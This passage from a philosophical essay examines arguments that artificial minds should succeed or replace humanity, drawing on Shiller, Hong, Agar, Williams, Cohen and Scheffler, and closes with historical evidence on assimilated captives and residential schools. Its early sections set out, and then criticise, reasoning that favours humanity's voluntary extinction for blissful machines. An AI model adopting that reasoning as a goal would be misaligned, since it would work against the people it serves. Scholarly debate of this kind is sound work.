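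### An argument for letting humanity end

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), made a more exact case, in which "better" means that the successors' lives would go better for them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out traits that make human lives go badly, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
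3. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than humans can.
4. We should make later generations much better off whenever the cost to us is comparatively small, even if this changes who will exist.
5. So once such creatures are possible, we should bring about humanity's extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller assumed the first two steps and argued for the fourth. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations, even though different people would exist if we acted differently. Shiller found no good way to accept this while denying that we should make large improvements. Because of the non-identity problem, we usually choose between a group whose lives go better and one whose lives go worse, rather than raising or lowering any particular person's well-being. Most big policies also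 do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

Shiller ruled out forcing replacement on people or asking anyone to commit suicide. He imagined people choosing artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation being much smaller than the last. The last humans need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial children. He left open whether anyone has a duty to do this, since a right to reproductive freedom may permit people to have natural children. He claimed only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do. In a footnote, however, he said it was about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose.

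Ruling out force makes the argument much easier to accept but its third and fourth steps harder to apply. If many people go on wanting children and grandchildren, humanity won't die out voluntarily, and giving up those hopes may not seem a small loss to them. The word "comparatively" gives them little protection, because almost any human loss is comparatively small if the machines' lives would be good enough.

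Shiller considered the objection that imperfection makes our lives better, for instance because an achievement means more when we might have failed. He replied that designers could give artificial creatures whatever limits were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have just the right amount of misery by luck. We don't teach children to manage money badly so that they will later enjoy being solvent. His reply seems right, but it assumes that the designers would know which limits improve a life, and they would reach different answers depending on which theory of well-being they used.

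Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thought it would probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies and minds not designed for easy repair, and he pointed out that AI was advancing much faster than efforts to remove human failings. But AI has mostly advanced in what machines can do, which is not evidence that their lives are going well, or that they have lives at all. His argument about resources is stronger. Even perfected humans would need food and space, and artificial creatures might need much less of both.

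Shiller also considered whether humans add valuable diversity to the world. He answered that designed creatures could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that people have destroyed much natural diversity. If the species itself had value, he added, we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. This answers someone who values humans only for variety. A government might likewise preserve one village as a living museum while the rest of the valley emptied, but the villagers keep up their rites because they think they owe them to the spirits, not to make the nation more varied. Shiller treated attachment to humanity as a bias like favouring one's own race, which many philosophers would dispute.

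He admitted that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He called it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds. This is a large concession, because nobody could reverse the change to machine successors.

### Counting well-being

Frank Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, opposes replacement, but he showed how hard it is for a welfarist to avoid. Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on the well-being of those in it. Hong supposed that the resources for one happy human could instead support ten artificial beings, each with 100 times as much well-being. If we give the human a well-being of 1, common welfarist measures produce these results:

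| Measure | One human | Ten artificial beings |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average well-being | 1 | 100 |
| Sum of the square roots of each being's well-being | 1 | 100 |
| Total, counting no being's well-being above 1 | 1 | 10 |

Replacing only some of the humans with machines also raises the average. In a population of 100 humans, replacing one raises the average from 1 to about 10. If each replacement is an improvement, the best population contains no humans.

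The square root is one way to express prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. It favours giving a little to a human over giving the same amount to a machine that already has plenty. But the ten machines don't exist yet. Each would count for 10 under the square root, so creating them would add 100 in place of the human's 1. Even someone who sees no value in well-being beyond the human level would have to accept that ten good lives are better than one.

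Hong assumed that the machines would have this well-being. Someone who is unsure might multiply the well-being in each outcome by its probability. With a 1% chance that the machines feel anything, ten of them would have an expected total of 10, still ten times the human's. A person who maximised expected total well-being would therefore replace humanity even with a 99% chance that nobody would feel anything afterwards. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warned that utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to achieve it.

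### Better for whom?

A strong person-affecting view, on which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for some particular person, would rule out these calculations. If existing can't be better for a person than never having existed, creating ten blissful machines benefits nobody, so replacing future humans with them is not an improvement.

Hong illustrated the problem with a choice about the environment. Suppose that if we conserve it, people now alive have a well-being of 100, and so do the future people who will exist as a result. If we exploit it, people now alive have 110, but different future people will exist, with only 50. Exploiting seems plainly worse, but on a strong person-affecting view it isn't, because everyone now alive gains and the future people with 50 would not otherwise have existed.

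The view also has to treat a great many populations as incomparable. Suppose a human population and a mixed population of humans and machines were equally good. If one machine in the mixed population then became much happier and nothing else changed, the mixed population would be better than before, and so better than the human population. But nobody in the human population would be better off in it, so the view implies that it isn't better. The two populations therefore weren't equally good to begin with. The example of the improved village showed in the same way that the old village and the city weren't equally good.

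On a weaker view, benefits to particular people are only one of the things that matter. We can condemn the exploiter on this view, but the machines' vast well-being could also outweigh the fact that replacement benefits nobody. Even the strong view implies only that replacing humanity wouldn't be better, not that it would be worse.

### Giving priority to groups

Hong proposed giving priority to worse-off groups as well as to worse-off individuals. He adds up the well-being of each group separately and then applies a function that rises more and more slowly:

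O = g(H) + g(M)

O is the overall value of the outcome, H is the total well-being of humans, M is the total well-being of machines, and g might be the square root. Because g flattens out, extra resources do less good the more a group already has.

Suppose humans get x% of all resources and machines get the rest, and that machines turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently. The value is then √x + √(1,000 × (100 − x)). Hong found that it is highest when humans get about 0.1% and machines about 99.9%. The same formula gives these values for other shares:

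| Share for humans | Value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 316.2 |
| 0.1% | 316.4 |
| 1% | 315.6 |
| 50% | 230.7 |
| 100% | 10.0 |

So in this version it is better to keep some humans, but only slightly. Giving humans 0.1% is only about 0.05% better than giving them nothing, and giving them 1% is worse than giving them nothing. With a logarithm in place of the square root, the best split is an even one, however efficient the machines are, and leaving humans with nothing is infinitely bad. Hong's assumptions about well-being don't determine which curve to use. If we choose the curve because it gives humans a share we like, the result mostly reflects our judgement about the share.

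The theory also needs a way to decide what counts as a group. If every individual is a group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If humans and machines form a single group, it becomes one of the standard views and favours replacement again. Hong suggested that relevant groups often help explain large differences in well-being, but he thought that to identify them we must also consult our judgements about which distributions are better. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but someone who doesn't already think humans should get a share may not accept the grouping that gives them one.

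Splitting one group into two causes another problem. A group with a total of 1,000 contributes about 31.6 under the square root. If people start to oppress its bald members slightly and the group splits into two, with totals of 500 and 499, the two groups together contribute about 44.7. To avoid saying that oppression has improved the world, Hong held that we can't compare populations made up of different groups. But then he also can't say that this oppression has made the world worse, or whether creating the machines in the first place would be better or worse. Humanity already exists, so he can still say that once machines exist too, letting humans die out would be worse.

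Hong's theory can also give too little weight to people with very little. He imagined a few rich royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the poor are numerous enough, their total well-being exceeds the royals', and the theory may imply that adding one royal with a mediocre life is better than doubling every poor person's well-being. He suggested changing how a group's well-being adds up, or accepting the result as part of what human survival requires.

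The theory would also give extra weight to small cultures. Hong mentioned Cantonese speakers in China, whose schools and news channels might deserve some priority, and the villagers could make the same case for a school in their language. The fourteen-year-old girl might ask whether she would benefit from the group's gain.

### Successors as insurance

In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed artificial successors as a last resort in case climate change or an incurable virus makes extinction likely. They don't think humanity should step aside. They took their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to learn to imitate her dying daughter. Humanoid robots could likewise copy the knowledge, habits and affections of particular people.

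They thought such robots would probably not be conscious but would still preserve some of what is valuable about humans. The robots could add to knowledge, behave morally and perhaps restart life from chemicals. Here "better" means better than an Earth where all of that is gone, a much lower standard than Shiller's.

Humanity would have to decide which traits to copy into its successors, and Lavazza and Vilaça doubted that people with such different values could agree by voting. They suggested that people might vote to leave the choice to a machine-learning system, which would look for the traits that best express humanity's "better angels". But someone would need a standard for choosing the system's training examples and goal, and people would then disagree about that standard instead.

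Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, replied that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of artificial successors might stop a hostile superintelligence from interfering with the plan. Erler pointed out that such a network should also be able to stop the superintelligence from killing everyone. He accepted that some insurance might still be wise, since prevention could fail.

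Erler's main doubt was about whether the successors would be conscious. Few people would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if they wrote great books or played brilliant chess without being aware of it. A world of such beings, with nobody conscious to read the books, doesn't seem much better than an empty one. Erler thought the case would be much stronger if the successors were conscious, but Shiller had only assumed an answer to that question.

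### When one measure is all that counts

Some advocates look for a measure broader than well-being, such as complexity or intelligence. The idea has some appeal because people value many complex things, but it is less convincing when we imagine having as much complexity or intelligence as possible.

One standard definition of a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. By that definition, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, because no short program can produce the random letters. Entropy, a measure of disorder, is greatest when matter has spread out into featureless gas. Minimizing entropy instead might leave the universe frozen near absolute zero. Maximizing intelligence doesn't lead to such an obviously absurd result, perhaps only because nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to find one.

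An advocate who replies that random letters are not the kind of complexity that matters must explain which kind does. They will probably mention things like beauty, understanding or love, which people valued before anyone proposed complexity as a measure. The villagers could have the same argument with an official who measured their progress by years of schooling. More schooling might be good for the children, but nobody would want them to spend most of their lives in class.

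This objection doesn't rule out every argument for succession. Someone might come to know an artificial person over many years, find it wiser and kinder than themselves, and want it to carry on after them in place of a child. They would be judging it much as people judge friends, without trying to maximise any quantity. Such a preference could be mistaken, especially if the company that made the machine had designed it to win affection. Someone can also want an artificial heir without thinking that everybody should have one, or that humanity should end.

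### What the label leaves out

The argument about artificial heirs may not interest people who hope to become machines themselves. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argued in October that the term “AI successionism” makes these people easy to overlook. Journalists use it for people who would let separately created AIs displace us, but Torres thinks many more people in Silicon Valley want a transformed version of ourselves, such as uploaded minds, to take over as a posthuman species. They may strongly oppose AI successionism and still favour a future without human beings as we know them.

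In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) gives the investor Peter Thiel as an example. When an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time, said yes, and then added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres also cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that humans will have to merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploaded minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits.

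These examples show an interest in radical change, but not always a wish for unaltered humans to disappear. Torres distinguishes the view that posthumans should replace ordinary humans from the view that the two should coexist, and grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Torres argues against coexistence on the grounds that posthumans would regard us as useless and want our resources. That prediction may be right, but people who disagree with it can sincerely want both groups to live.

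But Torres is right that the label can mislead, because it groups people by where the successors come from. A parent who wants humans to have grandchildren may lose as much if everyone uploads as if machines take over. If Moravec was right that a person is a pattern, those who upload would live on in another form, but if he was wrong, they would die and leave behind machines that remembered their lives and believed they were the same people.

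## The case for judging the future by human standards

Most arguments for succession rest on the claim that machines could have more of something, such as well-being or intelligence, than humans do. Opponents can dispute that claim, but they can also deny that it would justify succession. They might argue that human standards are the right ones for human choices, so people have no reason to bring about a future that is good only by some other standard. They might also argue that people are entitled to keep what they value without having to show that it is the best thing available.

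Someone can accept either claim without the other. A villager might insist on judging the school by village values and find that those values favour it. Her neighbour might admit that the city is better by every standard he can think of, and still stay where he is.

### Values for one species

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, made the case for human standards in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). The books deal more with changing people, including by copying their minds into computers, than with machines built from scratch. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which would bring people up to or near the best that humans can now do, but rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond it, for example to an intellect much greater than Einstein's.

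Agar's reason is a view he calls species relativism, that what members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, a discussion of *Humanity's End*, supported him with the example of chimpanzees. They are our close relatives, but few of us would take much joy in grooming each other for lice. In *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blogger reconstructed Agar's reasoning roughly like this:

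1. People should do what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what might not.
2. Members of one species may properly value things that have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living have no value for humans.
5. So people should not pursue it.

The argument depends heavily on claims about what might happen. Agar holds that when an outcome could be very bad, those who want to take the risk must show that they can avoid that outcome. Without some limit, that rule would forbid almost anything, including having children, who may also grow up to value things their parents don't care about. A life can also lack value for us without being bad for us, just as people can share a forest with animals whose pleasures mean nothing to them. The argument is much stronger if the new beings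 would replace humans or take what humans need, and Agar did think the two groups probably could not coexist.

Agar calls the policy of judging by human standards the anthropocentric ideal. He contrasts it with an objective ideal, which measures an enhancement only by how much it increases a capacity. A treatment that let people live for a thousand years would be an enormous gain by the objective ideal. But Agar suspects that people with so much life to lose would become terrified of accidents, and that their attachments to the people and causes they now love might weaken. They could therefore be worse off by human standards.

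He denies that this makes him a cultural relativist, and he thinks boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures. So he can condemn bride capture wherever it happens, and his relativism applies only beyond humanity. He also allows that different species may have some things in common, such as pain.

But differences in values may not match the boundaries between species. Agar uses the standard biological definition of a species as a group whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. Blackford doubted that radical enhancement would create a barrier to breeding. People who had stopped ageing might marry mainly among themselves, as rich people in Hollywood do, but they could still have children with anyone else. Agar's definition would therefore count them as human even if their values became very strange, and would exclude a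 machine that had learned from human writing even if its values were familiar.

Blackford also thought the values all humans share are too thin to settle much. People everywhere have valued the security of their society, loved their kin and felt sympathy for at least some others. Beyond that, their values differ greatly, and some disputes within a single country look permanent. Shared values might even favour enhancement. In an exchange with the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler about mortality, Niko Kolodny asked why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human", and Blackford suspected that it may be in our nature to do so. If he is right, human standards may include a wish to outgrow human limits and need not include a wish to remain human.

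But even thin values can count against some futures. A world with no human children does badly by a standard based on love of kin, but a world in which people live longer and think faster might do well. Human standards therefore give people more reason to oppose replacement than to oppose gradual transformation. Blackford saw no duty to remain human, but he assumed that everyone wants to keep the social bonds that depend on empathy. He also wanted radical changes to come in stages, with time to assess them.

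Blackford was much less patient with appeals to the universe. In a 2014 book, Ted Chu urged humanity to create "cosmic beings" who would carry evolution forward, and argued that human happiness is not an end in itself. Blackford asked where such a duty could come from. Laws and moral codes don't impose it, few people want this future, and it would not include us. People who find the vision exciting may pursue it, but Blackford saw no reason for the rest of us to do so unless it served something we already cared about. The same question applies to Sutton's suggestion that AI is the universe's next step.

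### Important to whom?

Williams gave a fuller answer to such appeals in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death. He thought the universe had no scale of importance on which humans could rank high or low. People once believed that humans had a definite importance in the universe, usually because they mattered to God. Those who now feel that humans are insignificant often still assume that such a scale exists, and place us very low on it.

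If Williams was right, people who put humans first need not claim that humans are more important in an absolute sense. They may mean only that humans are more important to us, which he thought was hardly surprising. When we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are.

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who popularized the word "speciesism", thinks that how wrong it would be to kill a creature depends on its own capacities, such as self-awareness. Williams asked why those capacities should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, we value human beings too. If they count because the world is better for containing them, the argument relies on the scale of importance again. One could ask the same about Faggella's comparison of consciousness to a flame. He may value consciousness and want it to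 spread, but someone else may care more about the human beings who carry it.

This puts the two views on the same footing, but it doesn't refute Singer's. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defended Williams but granted that he had no real argument against someone who values consciousness and reason and cares nothing for humanity as such. The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu thought Williams had also overlooked the possibility that we have a reason to relieve someone's pain because pain is bad, whether or not we disapprove of it. Grau answered that if such reasons exist, humans could also have one to care about humanity. So far, neither side has shown that the other is mistaken.

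Utilitarians sometimes imagine an observer who takes in all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Williams thought the observer's experience would be an unbearable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu objected that the observer would also take in the world's happiness. Grau doubted that this happiness would much console someone who felt every torment at once. He may be right, but that mostly shows that no human could bear to be the observer. A hospital manager can't grieve for every patient either, but should still count them all equally when allocating beds.

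### The benevolent aliens

Williams ended with a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and any cultural peculiarities that get in the way. Williams compared our situation to that of a group defending its identity against another group that wants to assimilate it. Some people would collaborate and others would resist, perhaps under the banner "Defend humanity". The resisters would be appealing to the same loyalty that Williams thought we already rely on whenever we give someone special consideration for being human.

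In a harder version of the case, Williams imagined that the aliens might be fair-minded, well informed and convinced that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. People who think morality should rise above any attachment to our own kind might have to agree, and they couldn't be sure that any reluctance they felt was not one more prejudice. Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?"

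Singer replied that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could find no alternative to removing us, but if that were so, he said, we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept it. Savulescu thought that self-interest could justify resistance even if morality required people to give way. Grau pointed out that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether a morality without loyalty to humanity could justify resisting.

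Singer's answer is consistent, and Williams's question doesn't show that it is wrong. But the story assumes that the aliens are benevolent and allows that they may be right about us. Colonial powers were also sure that they knew better, as Herskovits complained. People who learn that a more powerful group thinks the world would be better without them have good reason to doubt that judgment, even if they feel no special loyalty to their species.

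Williams also noticed that many people distrust group loyalty in the powerful and approve of it, up to a point, in the weak. The villagers' attachment to their language seems admirable partly because the nation is so much stronger than the valley. Humans are the powerful group now, and their loyalty to each other has often been bad for animals. After a handover to machines, humans would be in a position more like the villagers'.

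### Keeping what isn't the best

Loyalty is one reason to keep something that may not be the best. Another is that it already exists and has value. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011), a political philosopher of the left, defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something of greater value could replace them. He thought that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it, and that we can also value it because of its relation to us. He had used the same pencil eraser for decades and would have hated to lose it, even if he could have had one exactly like it.

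The villagers could say the same about their rites. If a composer in the capital wrote a more beautiful harvest ceremony, they could admire it and still keep their own. They couldn't defend bride capture this way, because Cohen's bias applies only to things that have value, and a custom isn't valuable just because it is old.

The bias is also not absolute, according to *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that contains the essay. An advocate of succession can accept the bias and offer a larger gain, as in Hong's example of ten very happy machines in place of one human. Calling something a bias doesn't tell us whether it is strong enough to outweigh such a gain.

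The strength of the reason to conserve humanity may depend on where it comes from. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traced it to people's attachments, which are painful to break. On that account, the reason would fade if people came to love machines and lost interest in having descendants. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) offers another explanation, that a thing's history can be part of its value. An old temple may then be better than a prettier new one, and people who keep it need not be biased. Humanity's long history would count in its favour in the same way, but a big enough gain could still outweigh it.

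Cohen's argument also fits existing people better than future ones. In the voluntary replacement that Shiller imagined, nobody alive would die early, but people would lose humanity as something that continues, with its families, languages and unfinished projects. Scheffler tried to explain why that matters to us in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asked readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone becomes infertile. Scheffler conjectured that many activities, from cancer research to writing books, would seem much less worthwhile. If so, the value we find in our own lives depends more than we realise on people who don't exist yet.

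In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler argued that our reasons to care about the human future come largely from love and from what we already value, which we usually want to last, rather than from a duty to produce as much well-being as possible.

Machines could carry on some of these activities, such as reading our novels or finishing our mathematics, though they would have no use for a cure for cancer. A ritual specialist in the village would probably take little comfort from knowing that robots would perform the rites in an empty valley. But Scheffler's conjecture is about how people would react, and reactions may vary. People already know that humanity will end some day, and most carry on with their lives.

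One recent opponent of successionism, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery, put a similar idea more bluntly in 2025, when she compared replacing humanity to swapping one's family for better people. Most parents know that some children are cleverer and kinder than theirs, but would be horrified by an offer to swap. The comparison shows why being better may not be enough to justify replacing humanity. But much of its appeal comes from love for particular people, and nobody has met the humans of the year 3000. Someone who feels no closer to them than to machines may not think of them as family.

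In 2026 the writer Rudolf Laine argued that people may protect themselves and their descendants, and may have goals without first justifying them in objective terms. Laine imagined someone walking through a forest who meets a stranger offering plastic plants. The stranger promises more of whatever the walker likes about real plants, and calls the walker backward for refusing. The walker can reasonably refuse without being able to define what is good about a forest.

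The example is persuasive partly because plastic plants sound worse. If the stranger had offered to bring back the huge trees that loggers felled centuries ago, the walker might have been foolish to refuse, though still entitled to. Laine's principle also protects people Laine disagrees with. An engineer who wants to build humanity's successor wouldn't need to justify that goal in objective terms either. To tell the engineer to stop, Laine needs a rule about what people may do to each other, such as that nobody may risk everyone else's future without their consent. The engineer would need a reason to accept that rule other than that Laine wants it.

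### The comparison with racism

Singer and Savulescu both compare loyalty to one's species with loyalty to one's race. Williams thought the two work differently. Racists who had to defend themselves rarely stopped at "he's black" and went on to make false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. Savulescu answered that this difference is accidental, since racists could have offered no further reason and people who favour humans could offer bad ones. Grau replied that Williams was describing how people actually think. That is true, but a racist who dropped the false claims and kept the preference would still be a racist, and Williams admitted that the difference didn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

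Williams also argued that the only question we can ask about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask for justifications or understand them. A white man who thought this was the only question to ask about black people would already be prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. Machines that could argue their own case would be more like the people this man ignores than like animals.

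Savulescu also called species membership arbitrary, since it depends on who can breed with whom or on genes. He asked us to suppose that half the people we know turn out to be made of silicon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, which he took to show that we don't value species. Grau replied that the ordinary idea of a human being is older and richer than the biologist's, and that our silicon neighbours would count as human. This defends Williams well but weakens the case for keeping machines out. If a silicon neighbour can be human in the sense that matters, a machine that had lived among us for years might be too, and Hanson's claim that AIs are our descendants would seem less strange.

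Agar had a different reply to the comparison. According to Bronstein, he distinguished racism and sexism, which harm existing people, from "mere existential prejudice", which concerns beings who may never exist. This seems the best reply when the question is whether to create successors at all. A couple who decide not to have a child haven't wronged the child. But even a preference about who comes into existence can be a prejudice. If a government tried to stop the villagers from having children because it despised them, it would insult the villagers, even though the children would never exist. Declining to build machine successors insults nobody until there are machines that can mind it. Agar's distinction would not excuse mistreating those machines, because they would already exist.

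### If machines prefer their own

If humans may favour humans, machines could presumably favour machines. Williams quoted the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who thought that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also in the right to strike it down. These judgements are consistent, just as two parents can each want the last place at a school for their own child without thinking that the other is behaving badly.

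But appealing to a preference for one's own people is not much help to the weaker side, since the settlers who took the Crow's land preferred their own people too. If that preference were enough to justify anything done in its name, the winner of any conflict would be justified. The weaker side would do better to appeal to a rule both could accept, such as a ban on taking what the other needs to live. Williams suggested something similar, a non-aggression pact and coexistence at a distance, for aliens too different from us to share a life with.

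Humans do have the advantage of deciding whether there will be another side. If we expect a conflict with machines to have no fair solution, that is a good reason not to build them, but it doesn't justify ignoring their interests once we have built them.

### Where sympathy leads

Judging by human standards may not protect humans, because those standards include sympathy for others. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) reviewed three books on why people should take animals and AI much more seriously. They argued that principles many people already accept could require far more radical changes than those recommended in the books.

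In one of their examples, we owe a creature concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences like pleasure and pain, and an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. The roughly 10¹⁹ insects would then count for as much as 10¹³ humans, over a thousand times the number of people alive. Another example starts from the principle that anything with at least a human's capacity for conscious deliberation deserves at least equal rights. If a great many AI systems soon have that capacity, and their interests conflict with ours, their interests might usually outweigh ours.

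People often reply that humans matter more because their minds are more sophisticated. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong found it suspiciously self-serving to think that humans are just above the threshold for priority over every other animal, and that no higher threshold exists for machines to cross. The philosopher Jeff Sebo allows humans to put themselves first to some extent for now, partly because they need to look after themselves to help others. But he thinks they might eventually have a duty to spend most of their resources on nonhumans. In their review of his book, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether that could mean people living modestly as janitors on a planet covered in server farms, with a 1% chance that the servers hosted a hundred trillion blissful AIs.

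They did not endorse such a future. They claimed only that if certain common principles are right, humanity deserves much less priority than it now gets. One is tempted to accept that conclusion, while the other would rather change the principles.

Williams would have changed the principles. He never based the priority of humans on the quality of their minds, so a better mind would not threaten that priority. He thought that extending our sympathy to animals is part of being humane, but that nobody can care equally about all suffering and stay sane. His view avoids the calculation about insects, but people must still decide how much sympathy should count when it conflicts with loyalty. Agar's ideal doesn't settle this either, since sympathy and loyalty are both human values. The villagers had the same difficulty when kinship conflicted with freedom.

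### What a preference for humans can justify

People need little justification for refusing to be replaced by machines. Cohen, Scheffler and Panickssery all give reasons to want humanity to continue, and none of those reasons implies that machines are worthless. People can also refuse to be replaced while being willing to share the world with machines.

Favouring humans in a conflict is harder to justify, because someone on the other side loses. Grau claimed only that being human is one thing that can matter morally. He didn't say how much it matters, and he accepted that an animal might sometimes have a moral status equal to a human's or higher. Most people would think a firefighter is allowed to rescue a human child before a conscious robot, but far fewer would think the firefighter is allowed to leave the robot to burn in agony to save someone's furniture.

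Even if these arguments are right, conscious machines could still have a claim on us. Even Williams thought that critics of speciesism often had a point about how people treat animals. In *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, a blogger argued that people don't have to step aside for an AI that is better at thinking, which seems right. But the blogger also claimed to care nothing for the rights of an AI whose thinking merely resembles ours, while welcoming the idea of friendly, artistic aliens and cherishing some "people-y qualities" in animals. A machine with those qualities should be just as welcome. People could refuse to give up their place to such machines and still owe them help when they badly need it, especially if people created them.

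## What people gained and lost when cultures were assimilated

Nobody can ask the inhabitants of a machine civilisation whether the change was worth it, but many people have moved from one human culture to another, willingly or not, and some later said they were glad. Their approval may prove little. The accountant in the capital, for example, approves of her school, but it also shaped the values she judges it by. How serious this problem is depends on how the change happened and what else we know about the people it affected.

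### Captives who stayed

In the wars of colonial North America, Native American war parties carried off hundreds of settlers, and some captives later refused to go home. Benjamin Franklin saw this as evidence about the two ways of life. His 1753 *Letter to Peter Collinson* describes settlers whom Indians had captured young. Their friends ransom them and treat them tenderly, but they soon "become disgusted with our manner of life" and escape back to the woods. One man came home to a good estate, found it took some care to run, and gave it to his younger brother, keeping only a gun and a coat. Franklin added that Indian children raised by colonists also left for good after visiting their relatives.

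These captives seem to be what Mill called competent judges, since they had lived both ways, but hardly any of them said why they stayed. Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from captives who returned, and Axtell (1975), in *The White Indians of Colonial America*, had to rely largely on the stories they published. He concluded that people stayed because they found a strong sense of community, a great deal of love and unusual integrity, which the colonists also valued but achieved less often. If he was right, Indian life was better in these respects by the colonists' own standards.

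Captives who stayed with Indians seem to have been rarer than the stories implied. In *Crossing the Cultural Divide*, Vaughan and Richter traced 1,641 New Englanders whom Indian or French forces captured between 1675 and 1763. At least 754 returned, at least 194 died or were killed, and the fate of another 361 is unknown. Of the 229 who chose to stay, at least 202 settled among French Canadians. Only 24 certainly remained with Indians, and another 28 may have, so at most 3.2% of the captives became "white Indians". This doesn't prove Franklin wrong, because he was not writing only about New England.

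The captives who stayed with the French or the Indians were mostly young, and more of them were female than male, even though most captives were male.

| Captives | Share known to have stayed |
|---|---|
| All males | 9% |
| All females | 31% |
| Children aged 2 to 6 | About 18% |
| Boys aged 7 to 15 | Under 30% |
| Girls aged 7 to 15 | Almost 54% |
| Adults, 16 and over | Under 4% |

A girl taken captive at eight who refuses to leave at twenty has spent most of the life she remembers with her captors and may have forgotten her first language. Her refusal shows that she has become attached to her new family, which might have happened almost anywhere that treated her well. Captives taken as adults knew colonial life much better, and nearly all who could go home did. But their choice doesn't clearly show which life was better either, because many had husbands, wives or children in New England,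 some had watched their captors kill relatives, and ministers had taught them to expect torture and divine punishment if they took up Indian ways.

Ransom makes the numbers even harder to interpret. In the first two wars between the English and French colonies, about 28% of the captives went home by ransom or exchange and about 20% refused to return. In the third war, more than 60% went home by ransom or exchange and apparently only four or five people stayed. Canadian life can't have become so much less attractive in a few decades. Vaughan and Richter think the likely reason for the change is that Britain and France ordered their governors to release prisoners in 1750, whereas earlier negotiations had dragged on. Captives who waited years for a ransom had time to marry and have children. Some Indian families also hid their favourite adopted captives when envoys came to collect them.

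We also never hear from those who died. War parties often killed infants, old people and the sick instead of taking them on the long walk to Canada. If the captives who coped worst were also the most likely to die, the survivors' opinions are too favourable.

Finally, the two societies treated newcomers differently. Indian families adopted captives to replace dead relatives, and by 1700 the Iroquois Confederacy contained more outsiders and their descendants than ethnic Iroquois. Few colonists would accept an Indian as family, however English he became. In 1767 some prominent residents of Middletown, Connecticut, said they could never respect an Indian, "Christian or no Christian", enough to eat at the same table. People's choices to leave or stay are therefore weak evidence about whether farming is better than hunting. An Indian boy who left his English foster family may have been escaping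 contempt, and a captive who stayed with the Iroquois may have liked being a daughter in her new family.

### Children taken to school

Starting in the nineteenth century, the governments of Canada and the United States sent Indigenous children to boarding schools meant to replace their languages, religions and customs. In Canada, churches ran most of the schools, and in 1920 the government made schooling compulsory for Indian children aged seven to fifteen. If the only available school was residential, parents who kept a child at home risked a fine or prison. Some children did not see their families for years, and staff at some schools beat them for speaking their own language.

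Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission spent six years gathering records and heard from more than 6,000 witnesses, most of them former pupils of residential schools for Indigenous children. Its 2015 report called the schools part of a policy of cultural genocide and described hunger, disease, and physical and sexual abuse. The commission identified about 3,200 deaths, and in roughly a third of them neither the government nor the school had recorded the child's name. Between 1941 and 1945, pupils died at nearly five times the rate of other Canadian school-age children.

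In 2024 the US Department of the Interior reported on 417 federal Indian boarding schools that operated between 1819 and 1969. It confirmed at least 973 deaths and found 74 burial sites. The true number of deaths is probably higher, partly because schools sent some dying children home. Pember's *Sending them home to die* describes George Little Wound, who was gravely ill when the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania sent him back to Pine Ridge.

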